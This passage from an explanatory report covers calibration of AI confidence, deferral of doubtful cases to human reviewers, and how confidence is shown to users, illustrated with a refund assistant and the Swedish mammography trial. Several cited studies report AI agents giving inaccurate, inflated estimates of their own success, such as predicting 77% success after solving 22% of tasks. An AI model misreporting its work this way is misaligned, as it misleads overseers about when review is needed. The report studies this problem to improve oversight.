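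ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins. With all 1,000 claims in a single bin, the average confidence is 95.5%, the share right is 95%, and the ECE drops from 0.021 to 0.005, because overconfidence at the top cancels underconfidence at the bottom. Two published ECE figures are hard to compare unless they use the same bins. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The claims in the table score 0.046, and a constant confidence of 95% scores 0.048.

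A deployer can repair calibration afterwards through recalibration, which needs past cases with known outcomes. If claims given 60% confidence turn out to be right 80% of the time, software can replace 60 with 80 from then on. This brings the table's ECE to zero but leaves its AUROC at 0.75, because the claims keep the same ranking.

In an extreme case reported by Lin and colleagues (August 2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, worked through simulated household tasks and estimated its chance of success at every step. It tended to give higher estimates in failed runs than in successful ones (AUROC 0.293). Recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.650 to less than 0.001, but only by pushing all the estimates towards a constant of about 11%, the share of estimates that came from successful runs. That share was below the model's 32% success rate because failed runs were longer and so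 contributed more estimates. Judged on calibration error alone, the recalibrated model would have looked like the best estimator in the test.

Calibration varies widely among recent models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested models' stated confidence on a private set of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, so the retailer has to recheck its confidence figures after an upgrade.

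A model's stated confidence can still be somewhat useful for ranking problems that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It then attempted 87 of them. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, close to that of the refund table.

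### What changes when the system acts in steps

An agent gets a task right only if enough of its steps go right. Suppose the refund assistant needs ten steps, each is right 95% of the time, and any error makes the outcome wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even at 99% per step, the chance is about 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100.

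Errors in real workflows are rarely independent. If ten steps are each right 95% of the time but all depend on matching the message to the right order, they may fail together, and the task then succeeds 95% of the time. If instead no two steps ever fail on the same claim, the failures add up, and the task succeeds only 50% of the time. Perfectly calibrated confidence at each step is therefore compatible with any task success rate from 50% to 95%.

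Lin and colleagues measured this on the household tasks, using software that checked each step against an expert planner. For Qwen3.5-9B, another small open model, multiplying the steps' success rates predicted that 49% of runs would be error-free after 20 steps. The actual figure was 62%, because errors clustered in the same runs.

Multiplication also doesn't account for an agent's ability to recover. In runs that contained an error, the first one came about a third of the way through, and the model's average confidence in that step was 86%. In about 60% of these runs, the agent got back to where it had been before the error. Only 10% of them succeeded, and the main reason for failure was that the repair had used up the 50-step limit.

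Multiplying an agent's stated confidences creates more problems. On chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found that ECE rose from 0.16–0.20 for single steps to 0.36–0.53 for the whole chain. The product may also measure little more than the length of the run. When Matsnev multiplied GPT-5.1's step confidences on household tasks, the product separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, because failed runs took more steps and the extra steps alone lowered the product.

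Tools add uncertainty that estimates of the model's own reliability cannot cover. If the courier's tracking service reports the wrong parcel as delivered, the assistant may reason correctly from that record and still refuse a valid claim. Its token probabilities will be high, and repeated runs will agree. The retailer can reduce this risk by querying the service again or checking another source.

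A single confidence score also doesn't show why the system is unsure. If a customer with two kettles writes "my kettle broke", the assistant should ask which one. If the photograph could show either a fault or misuse, the customer can't resolve the doubt, so a clerk has to judge. Matsnev (June 2026) had agents report two numbers, one for confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request was. He tested this on household tasks in which he had deliberately made half the requests vague. Averaged over five models, the agents' F1 score for spotting vague requests, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. The method worked less well in a simulated shop, where GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only about one in ten vague requests.

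Agents in the same workflow may also make the same mistake. If a second assistant runs on the same model and reads the same order record, it will probably match the complaint to the same wrong kettle. Its agreement adds little evidence, although a log would show the two approvals as independent.

### Predicted and actual success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) compared predictions with results on 100 software tasks, most of which required changes to several files. Three models attempted the tasks, and agents built on the same model as each attempt estimated its chance of success. Before the work, the estimating agent could read the code but not run or change it. During the work, it saw the record of the attempt at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished change. The developers of all three models have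 since released newer ones.

| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before | Predicted at 25%, 50%, 75% | Predicted after | Predicted after, when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks, but after reviewing its finished work it predicted a 77% chance of success on average. Predictions made during the work fell by almost the same amount on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the decline does not show growing awareness of failure. Claude's average prediction of 17% near the end of the work was closer to its true success rate than its 61% afterwards, but it was little help in identifying which tasks had failed.

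Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards (AUROC of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude). Kaddour and colleagues suggest this is because a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. With only 100 tasks per model, the differences could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that seeing the finished work did not help much.

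The same experiment shows that agreement between models can be weak evidence that they are right, even when they come from different companies. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Matsnev found similar overconfidence outside programming. He tested GPT-5.1 and four other models on tasks in simulated shops, households and websites, with 100 tasks for each combination of benchmark and prompting method. GPT-5.1 was overconfident in every combination of the five benchmarks and three prompting methods, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66 based on its confidence at the last step.

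His experiment also suggests that asking an agent for its confidence may make it worse at its job. Average success across all models and benchmarks was 28.6% when the agent stated and explained its confidence at every step, 27.8% when it also kept these reports in its memory, and 27.0% when it estimated how incomplete the request was as well.

Matsnev attributes the loss to agents reasoning about whether the request was clear instead of about the task. For GPT-5.1, the loss was concentrated in the website tasks, where success fell from 32.1% to 19.2%, and in the shop tasks. Its success did not fall on the household tasks. The average drop of 1.6 points is small enough that it may be due to chance. Every arrangement included a request for confidence, so the experiment cannot show how the agents would have done without one.

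Measurements on newer models show the same problem in a milder form. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 questions that required searching for and combining several facts. It answered 71.7% correctly, compared with 65.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. But Gemini's calibration error was twice as large (0.248 against 0.125), and it was overconfident at every step.

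*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), an audit of question-answering agents, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was almost always between 90 and 100. Within that range, its confidence averaged about 98%, and about 82% of its answers were right. That 16-point gap is much smaller than Gemini 3 Pro's 55-point gap, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to show how far models have improved. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would also be hard to use for sorting answers, since nearly all of them fall in the same narrow range. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean evidence and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

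### Repairs

Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for faults instead of asking it whether the work was correct. In one task, a program was failing to return a book identifier, and a one-line change did not fix it. The ordinary reviewer judged the change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The fault-finding reviewer noticed that a later step would still drop the identifier and gave it 25%.

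Across all tasks, this instruction cut expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. The cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. All three models were still overconfident by 20 points or more.

An agent that looks for faults may simply lower all its estimates. GPT's estimates, for example, fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones. Ordinary recalibration of the standard estimates did better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini. These increases would mean that the estimates better separated successes from failures, but they were not statistically significant.

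Another way to improve confidence estimates is to use the agent's whole run instead of just its final answer. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) computed 48 features from an agent's token probabilities, such as how they change from step to step, how much they vary within a step, and their values in the first and last steps. They also included the number of steps. They then trained a simple statistical model on runs with known outcomes to turn these features into one confidence score.

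On Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard expert questions, the method reduced ECE from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, ECE fell from 0.454 to 0.102 and AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.706, which would be a useful gain for sorting cases. The tests used older models such as GPT-4.1, and an AI judge marked the answers, agreeing with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. The judge's error rate is larger than the ECE of 0.031, so the true calibration could be noticeably worse. The method also needs token probabilities, and in this form it produces its estimate only after the run ends, too late to prevent a wrong payment during it.

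Where token probabilities are unavailable, the deployer should at least compare the agent's estimates with a simpler predictor. On the household tasks, the number of steps taken so far predicted success better than Qwen3.5-9B's own forecasts (AUROC 0.755 against 0.533). In Gemini 3.1 Pro's short question-answering runs, the step count was about as good as chance (0.495), and the model's forecasts predicted success better.

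Recalibration also has to account for how far a run has progressed. In the question-answering test, Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident by 17 points at the first step and overconfident by 32 points at the sixth. Applying a single correction to all steps reduced the overall ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed the overconfidence at the late steps, when an agent is about to act on its answer.

All of these repairs depend on runs with known outcomes. Lin and colleagues found that 25 such runs improved calibration in about three-quarters of their trials, and 200 improved it in almost all of them. Adding more runs did not improve discrimination.

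The retailer could have clerks decide 200 past claims without seeing the assistant's recommendation, which would take 20 hours at six minutes each. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, it will make only about ten mistakes on those claims, too few to judge whether it tends to report low confidence when it is wrong. Finding about 50 mistakes would take 1,000 claims and 100 hours. The retailer would also have to repeat this when it changes the model or the prompt, or when the mix of claims shifts, as it probably does after Christmas.

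## Sending doubtful cases to a person

A confidence figure is useful only if it changes what happens to the claim. Usually the system hands a case to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold, which is called deferral. A deployer can pick a round number such as 90% for the threshold or calculate it from the costs of mistakes and reviews.

### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the system is right about a case, *c* the cost of a wrong decision, *r* the cost of a review and *h* the reviewer's own error rate. If the system decides alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. If a person reviews the case, the deployer pays *r* every time and *c* whenever the reviewer gets it wrong, which comes to *r* + *hc*. Deciding alone is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*c* < *r* + *hc*. Dividing by *c* and rearranging gives the rule that the system should decide alone when

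*p* > 1 − *h* − *r*/*c*

The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes Chow's rule as the special case in which the second decider is always right, so *h* is zero and the threshold is 1 − *r*/*c*.

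Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the retailer €200 on average, counting complaints and lost customers. A review costs €8, and clerks get 5% of reviews wrong. The confidence threshold below which the assistant sends a case to a clerk is then 1 − 0.05 − 8/200 = 0.91. If clerks never made mistakes, the threshold would rise to 0.96, because reviews would be worth more. With the 5% error rate, the threshold can't exceed 0.95 however much mistakes cost, because above that level the assistant is more reliable than the clerk. The retailer may still want a clerk to decide a €900 claim, for accountability rather than accuracy. The calculations that follow leave out the separate rule that sends every claim above €200 to a clerk.

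Mistakes in one direction often do more harm than mistakes in the other. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River in the United States is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. For illustration, they gave a missed warm day the same weight as 100 reviews and a false alarm the same weight as three. If the reviewer is never wrong, the model may then call a day safe without review only if its chance of being wrong is at most 1%, but it may call a day too warm if that chance is at most 33%. Similarly, if a wrong refusal costs the retailer €200, a wrong payment costs €40 and the clerk is never wrong, the threshold would be 0.96 for refusals and 0.80 for payments.

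The formula is accurate only if *p* is the true value, but the assistant supplies an estimate. Suppose it estimates a 0.95 chance that its decision on a claim is right, when the true chance is 0.85. Because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.91, the assistant decides alone, at an expected cost of 0.15 × €200 = €30. A review would have had an expected cost of €8 + 0.05 × €200 = €18. The retailer loses an average of €12 on each such claim and probably does not notice, since no clerk looks at it.

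Underconfidence wastes money too. A claim with an estimate of 0.85 and a true chance of 0.95 goes to a clerk for €18 when the assistant could have settled it for €10. In both cases, the loss is *c* times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. An error that leaves the estimate on the correct side of the threshold costs nothing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The retailer should therefore check calibration mainly among claims that score around 0.91, because an average over all claims could hide a problem there.

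Different groups of cases may also need different thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the assistant is overconfident about refusals but well calibrated about payments, the retailer can raise the threshold for refusals alone.

### When there are too few reviewers

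On the day the retailer checked all 1,000 recommendations against the correct outcomes, 100 claims had a confidence of 80% or less, another 200 had 95%, and the rest had 99%. A threshold of 91% would send clerks the 100 claims with the lowest confidence. A threshold of 96% would send them 300, which would take 30 hours a day at six minutes each.

Those 30 hours would be well spent compared with checking claims at random. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for the smallest share of a system's outputs that a reviewer must check to reach a quality target:

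share ≥ (*t* − *s*) / ((1 − *s*) × *k*)

Here *s* is the share of outputs the system gets right by itself, *t* is the target share, and *k* is the share of errors the reviewer catches. With *s* at 55%, *t* at 80% and *k* at 65%, the reviewer must check at least 85% of outputs. For the retailer, with *s* at 95%, a target of 98% and clerks who catch 90% of the errors they see, the clerks must check two-thirds of claims, or 667 a day. The formula applies when reviewers see a representative mix of cases. The 300 claims with the lowest confidence contain 36 of the 50 errors, so reviewing only those would reach the same target with fewer than half the reviews.

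Now suppose the retailer has 13 hours of clerks' time, enough for 130 reviews. If the clerks try to handle all 300 claims, they have 2.6 minutes for each, and their error rate will probably rise. The retailer would do better to choose which 130 claims to review and decide in advance what happens to the other 170.

The obvious choice is the 130 claims with the lowest confidence. But a clerk may find the same claims hard. Suppose the 300 claims fall into three kinds, and the photograph claims are the 100 with the lowest confidence:

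| What the doubt is about | Claims | Assistant right | Clerk right | Saving per review, after the €8 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the photograph show a fault or misuse? | 100 | 80% | 85% | €2 |
| Which of two similar orders does the customer mean? | 100 | 90% | 99% | €10 |
| Did the parcel arrive late? | 100 | 94% | 97% | −€2 |

If the clerks start with the lowest-confidence claims, they review all 100 photograph claims and 30 of the order claims. They prevent about seven mistakes, and the retailer saves €320 after paying for the reviews. If they start with the claims where their review helps most, they review all 100 order claims and 30 of the photograph claims. They prevent between 10 and 11 mistakes, and the retailer saves €1,060.

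Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, with room for *k* reviews, the cheapest policy is to review the *k* cases with the largest expected saving, stopping early if the saving falls to zero. The saving is (1 − *p*)*c* − *r* − *hc*, where each case has its own *p*, *c* and *h*. Because the largest savings come first, each additional reviewer is worth less than the last. At the retailer, an extra hour of clerks' time would cover ten more photograph claims and save only €20. Reviewing the late-parcel claims would lose money even with unlimited staff, so the retailer needs at most 20 hours of review a day instead of 30.

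If some reviews take longer than others, the retailer should rank claims by saving per minute. It cannot rank a day's claims before they arrive, so it would use recent weeks to find the level of saving that about 130 claims a day exceed, and send a clerk any new claim above that level. The assistant can settle the 70 remaining photograph claims at an expected cost of €40 each, compared with €38 if a clerk reviewed them. The retailer therefore loses little by not sending them to a clerk, though it may prefer to pay the customer when in doubt.

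Human review makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer is right more often than the system on the cases sent for review. In the river study, the model was right on about 93% of those cases, and a simulated reviewer with 90% accuracy made the results worse. A less accurate reviewer can still be worthwhile if they prevent the more serious kind of mistake, but a deployer that wants accuracy has to compare the reviewer and the system on the same cases.

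### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold is based only on how likely the system is to be right. Learning to defer trains software to choose between the system and the person, based also on how likely the person is to be right.

The training data consist of past cases with the correct outcome, the system's answer and the person's answer. A second model, often called a rejector, reads each case and picks whether the system or the person should decide it. During training, it is penalized when the decider it picked was wrong, and the cost of a review is added whenever it picked the person. It should learn to send order mix-ups to the clerks and keep late parcels for the assistant, without anyone drawing up a table of which cases go where.

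Some versions train the main system together with the rejector, so that the system can concentrate on the cases it will keep. As *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* points out, these methods do not work for a model that the deployer cannot retrain. A retailer that rents its model from a supplier can therefore train only the rejector.

The results so far are mixed. Yu and colleagues compared several policies on 1,208 days of river data, measuring average daily cost, with one review costing 1. A policy that took costs into account when choosing answers but never used a reviewer cost 0.596. Chow's rule, applied to the model's confidence, cost 0.416 and sent 31% of days to review. A trained estimator that combined confidence with other signals, such as disagreement between models, cost 0.567 and sent 44%. Two learning-to-defer methods cost 1.048 and 1.310, more than the 1.0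 that a perfect reviewer checking every day would cost.

The trained estimator separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the model's confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but it still cost more. Missing a warm day was so expensive that the decision depended on whether the risk was above or below 1%, and the estimator had to learn such small risks from 1,195 past days. The two learning-to-defer methods were adaptations that left the main model unchanged and learned from simulated expert decisions. They may do better with real experts and more data. The trained estimator beat Chow's rule on six of 12 other prediction models.

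A deployer with little data should probably start with something like the table above, which needs only a few kinds of case and a measured accuracy for each. Measuring accuracy still takes some work. If clerks get 85 of 100 photograph claims right, their true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 78% to 92%, so the retailer could not be sure that they beat the assistant's 80%. The clerks must also decide these test claims without seeing the assistant's recommendation, or the measurement will partly reflect the assistant's accuracy.

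### "Undecided" as an answer

A system with a threshold first chooses between paying and refusing, then checks whether it was confident enough. Another design makes "undecided" a possible answer from the start. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a small company's model that reads a text and answers yes, no or "to be decided" (TBD). In some of its training examples, TBD is the correct answer. For instance, a text saying that a manager approved one new project this quarter does not establish whether the manager approved all of them.

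The design separates missing evidence from conflicting evidence, which a low confidence score mixes together. One claim may have no photograph, while another has a blurred photograph and two conflicting courier records. A clerk can weigh the conflicting records but can do little about a missing photograph except ask for it.

The deployer decides what happens when the model gives an undecided answer, such as a review, a request for evidence or a refusal. The retailer might send a claim with a photograph to a clerk, ask the customer for a photograph if the claim has none, and refuse the claim if the customer doesn't reply within 30 days. The refusal letter should say that the customer can reopen the claim, because the retailer refused it for lack of a reply rather than on its merits.

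A deployer can still add a threshold. In Chandrasekaran's design, any yes or no whose probability falls below the threshold becomes TBD. Each decision's record includes the model version, the probabilities, the threshold in force and the final answer. The threshold is stored outside the model, so a manager could make the system more cautious, or much less cautious, in a few seconds without retraining it. If the retailer lowered its threshold from 0.96 to 0.91, the assistant would decide 900 claims a day alone instead of 700. The retailer should treat this as a change of policy, with a date, a reason and a named person who approved it. Before making the change, it can also apply the new threshold to last month's claims to see which customers would have been affected.

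Training a model to say "undecided" does not make it reliable at recognising undecided cases. On a test set of 44,597 examples, the model answered 82.6% correctly. The right answer was TBD for 14,064 of the examples, but the model answered yes to 1,729 of these and no to 1,143, about a fifth in total. The company ran this evaluation itself, mostly on public collections of sentence pairs rather than business decisions, so the results may not carry over to refund claims.

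### The Swedish mammography trial

In European breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The large randomised trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) tested whether an AI score could determine which scans need a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Scans that the software failed to analyse went through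 standard reading.

The score estimates the risk of cancer rather than the chance that the AI is right, but it can be used to route scans in a similar way. The programme gives less human attention to scans with low scores.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. A screening method that misses more cancers should lead to more interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

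| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

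Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the trial does not establish that AI caused the reduction. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be somewhat higher with AI. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the method if it was no more than 20% worse, and 1.18 is just within that limit. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also notes that the reduction was not statistically significant, whereas ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) attributes it to AI.

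The gain in sensitivity was significant, but finding more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm would also raise sensitivity. Hernström and colleagues' results offer some reassurance, because the AI group had no more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts than the comparison group, and most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones.

The trial also cannot show how much of the improvement came from routing. Radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score, and for scores of 8 and above they could turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. The researchers wanted the scores to help radiologists recall fewer healthy women from the low-risk group and miss fewer cancers in the high-risk group. Routing explains the reduced workload, but the scores and marks may have contributed more than routing to the detection of additional cancers.

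Radiologists had instructions to recall women whom the system ranked in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

MASAI took place in one country, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so the results may not carry over to less experienced ones. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial gives no evidence about what would happen if nobody looked at the low-risk scans. By contrast, nobody looks at the refund claims that the assistant settles alone. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already started to introduce the method.

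### Mistakes that never reach a reviewer

Deferral doesn't catch mistakes the system makes with high confidence. A threshold of 0.91 leaves 30 of the day's 50 mistakes with the assistant. A threshold of 0.96 still leaves 14, all on claims with a confidence of 99%. Clerks would review those claims only if the retailer sent them nearly everything.

Breast screening has the same problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on past scans. The older version gave a score of 10 to only 45.0% of interval cancers, so under the MASAI rules, the other 55% would have had a single reader. Some of these cancers may not have been visible yet, in which case a second radiologist could not have found them either. The newer version raised the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 from 87.1%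 to 93.5%, but radiologists were already finding those cancers. The share of interval cancers with a score of 10 barely changed, at 44.5%.

One partial remedy is to send unfamiliar cases to a person even when the model is confident. Yu and colleagues measured how far each day's data lay from the training data and treated the model as no better than a coin toss beyond a certain distance. When they applied the system to ten other river stations, this check flagged every case, so a person had to review them all. Reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only with perfect reviewers and no limit on their time. The check detects unfamiliar cases but does not show which of the system's answers to them are wrong. If the retailer started selling electric bicycles, this check would send every bicycle claim to a clerk until the retailer had enough outcomes to judge the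 assistant's work on them.

Deferral also distorts reviewers' view of the assistant's accuracy. At a threshold of 0.91, one in five of the recommendations that clerks see is wrong, compared with one in 30 of those they don't see. A clerk who judges the assistant by her own queue will think it much worse than it is, and may start rejecting good recommendations.

Deferred claims are harder than average, so the clerks' error rate on them is likely to be higher. If the retailer measures *h* as 5% on ordinary claims, but clerks get 15% of photograph claims wrong, the right threshold for photograph claims is 0.81 instead of 0.91. Six minutes may also be too short when every claim in the queue is difficult.

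Reviewers' corrections can hide how well an AI system performs on its own, which Azevedo calls masking. In one of his examples, a system is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, so the finished work is 90% right. A manager who sees only the finished work might credit the system with the reviewer's corrections and give it more authority.

The usual answer to these problems is to send reviewers a random sample of the cases the system decided alone, like the 2% check that "act and report" already requires. At 900 claims a day, that is 18. The software should mix them into the ordinary queue without a label or a recommendation. Clerks then see some routine claims, and the retailer learns how often the assistant is wrong when it is confident. To estimate the assistant's overall error rate, the retailer can combine this with how often the assistant's original recommendations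 on the deferred claims were wrong, before any correction.

The estimate improves slowly. With 30 mistakes in 900 claims, a daily sample of 18 finds an average of three mistakes every five days. After 30 days, the retailer would have checked 540 claims and found about 18 mistakes, which suggests an error rate between roughly 2% and 5%. If the error rate suddenly doubled, the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance in the first week.

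The retailer can improve on this by sampling more heavily where it expects mistakes. If it checks 1% of the claims with 99% confidence and 5% of those with 95%, it reviews 17 claims a day and finds about 50% more mistakes. To estimate the total number of mistakes, it then counts each one found in the first group as 100 and each one in the second as 20, because it checked 1 in 100 claims in the first group and 1 in 20 in the second.

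Even so, a random sample corrects very few individual decisions, because it includes only about one of the 30 customers a day who get a wrong outcome from the assistant alone. The retailer can use the results to decide whether to raise the threshold or stop using the assistant for some kinds of claim, but a customer who was wrongly refused still has to notice the mistake and contest it.

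## Telling users how sure the system is

A customer may have only the retailer's message to help them spot a wrong refusal, while a clerk has a recommendation on the screen and about six minutes to decide. The retailer has several ways to tell them how sure the assistant was, and some leave them with much more work than others.

### Forms of display

| Form | Example from the refund assistant | What the reader has to do |
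|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Refuse, 85% confident" | Know what the number measures and decide whether 85% is enough |
| Label | "High confidence" | Guess where the line between high and low lies |
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but this looks like misuse" | Judge how much doubt the phrase carries |
| Highlighted words | The word "misuse" shaded red | Work out whether doubt about a word is doubt about the decision |
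| Score for each reasoning step | Order 97%, date 95%, cause of the damage 60% | Find the weak step and check it |
| Sources | Links to the photograph and the refund terms | Open them and compare them with the answer |
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" | Check everything, or nothing |
| Question | "Which of your two kettles broke?" | Answer it |

Highlighting often uses token probabilities, so a clerk may see "defect" in red and doubt the diagnosis when the only competitor was "fault".

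A general disclaimer appears on every message, so if 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, it can't show users which ones. It may still be worth having. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Metzger and colleagues (2024) in which disclaimers about a model's limits reduced excessive trust.

Sources let readers check the answer itself, but they help only if someone opens them. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that chatbots sometimes misrepresent or invent their sources.

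### What people take "confidence" to mean

Warren and colleagues, from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, began by interviewing eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 in March 2025. The interviewees saw mock-ups of a chat about a medicine's side effects, with the chatbot's confidence shown as a percentage, a label, a label with a dropdown, or a change of wording.

All eight people interviewed wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, which is how engineers use it. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One woman thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview.

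A clerk who reads "85% confident" as a one-in-seven chance of error has a reason to look again, but one who reads it as "already checked" has a reason to move on. Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed exact, though some objected that a number means little without an explanation of where it came from.

In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month, the share who thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure ranged from 79% for health advice to 42% for role-play and games. About 95% checked answers at least some of the time but not always. They mostly searched online, opened the chatbot's sources or read what other people had written. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods, perhaps because few people think of it.

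### First impressions

The team's experiment followed in June 2025, with 5,151 American adults. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates when pushed, or what dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol to take. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

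The screenshots also differed in what appeared with the answer: nothing, a confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence about whether the sources agreed. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

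The researchers varied high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was correct, so the indicators carried no information about correctness. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, those shown high confidence still rated the answer's accuracy higher on average (3.77) than those shown low confidence (3.62). Correct answers were also rated 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The indicator therefore affected ratings about as much as actual correctness did, and both effects were small.

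The choice of indicator made little difference. Labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, by about 0.15 of a standard deviation, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. The researchers found no significant difference in perceived accuracy between the indicators after correcting for the number of comparisons.

After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator had no significant effect on trust or on their overall impression. This is unsurprising, because they no longer needed a clue to the answer. Trust fell by 1.4 points after a wrong answer and rose by less than half a point after a right one. The confidence level still mattered, and people lost more trust on average if they had seen high confidence.

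Warren and colleagues suggest that conservative indicators may be safer. This is true only up to a point, because an assistant that marked every claim "low confidence" would be as uninformative as one that marked every claim 95%.

Participants trusted the medical answers least, regardless of the confidence indicator. Warren and colleagues think the indicators also had less effect on medical questions, but they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level when they analyzed perceived accuracy.

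The experiment measured impressions of a single screenshot, and participants had no decision to make. Other experiments have looked at what people do.

### What people do with the display

Villavicencio and colleagues took many of their measures from Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), whose *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* tested hedged answers to medical questions. They say that in that study, a first-person hedge made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, and an impersonal hedge worked less well. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe the same study as showing less acceptance without better accuracy, but Kim and colleagues' abstract reports that accuracy rose with the first-person hedge.

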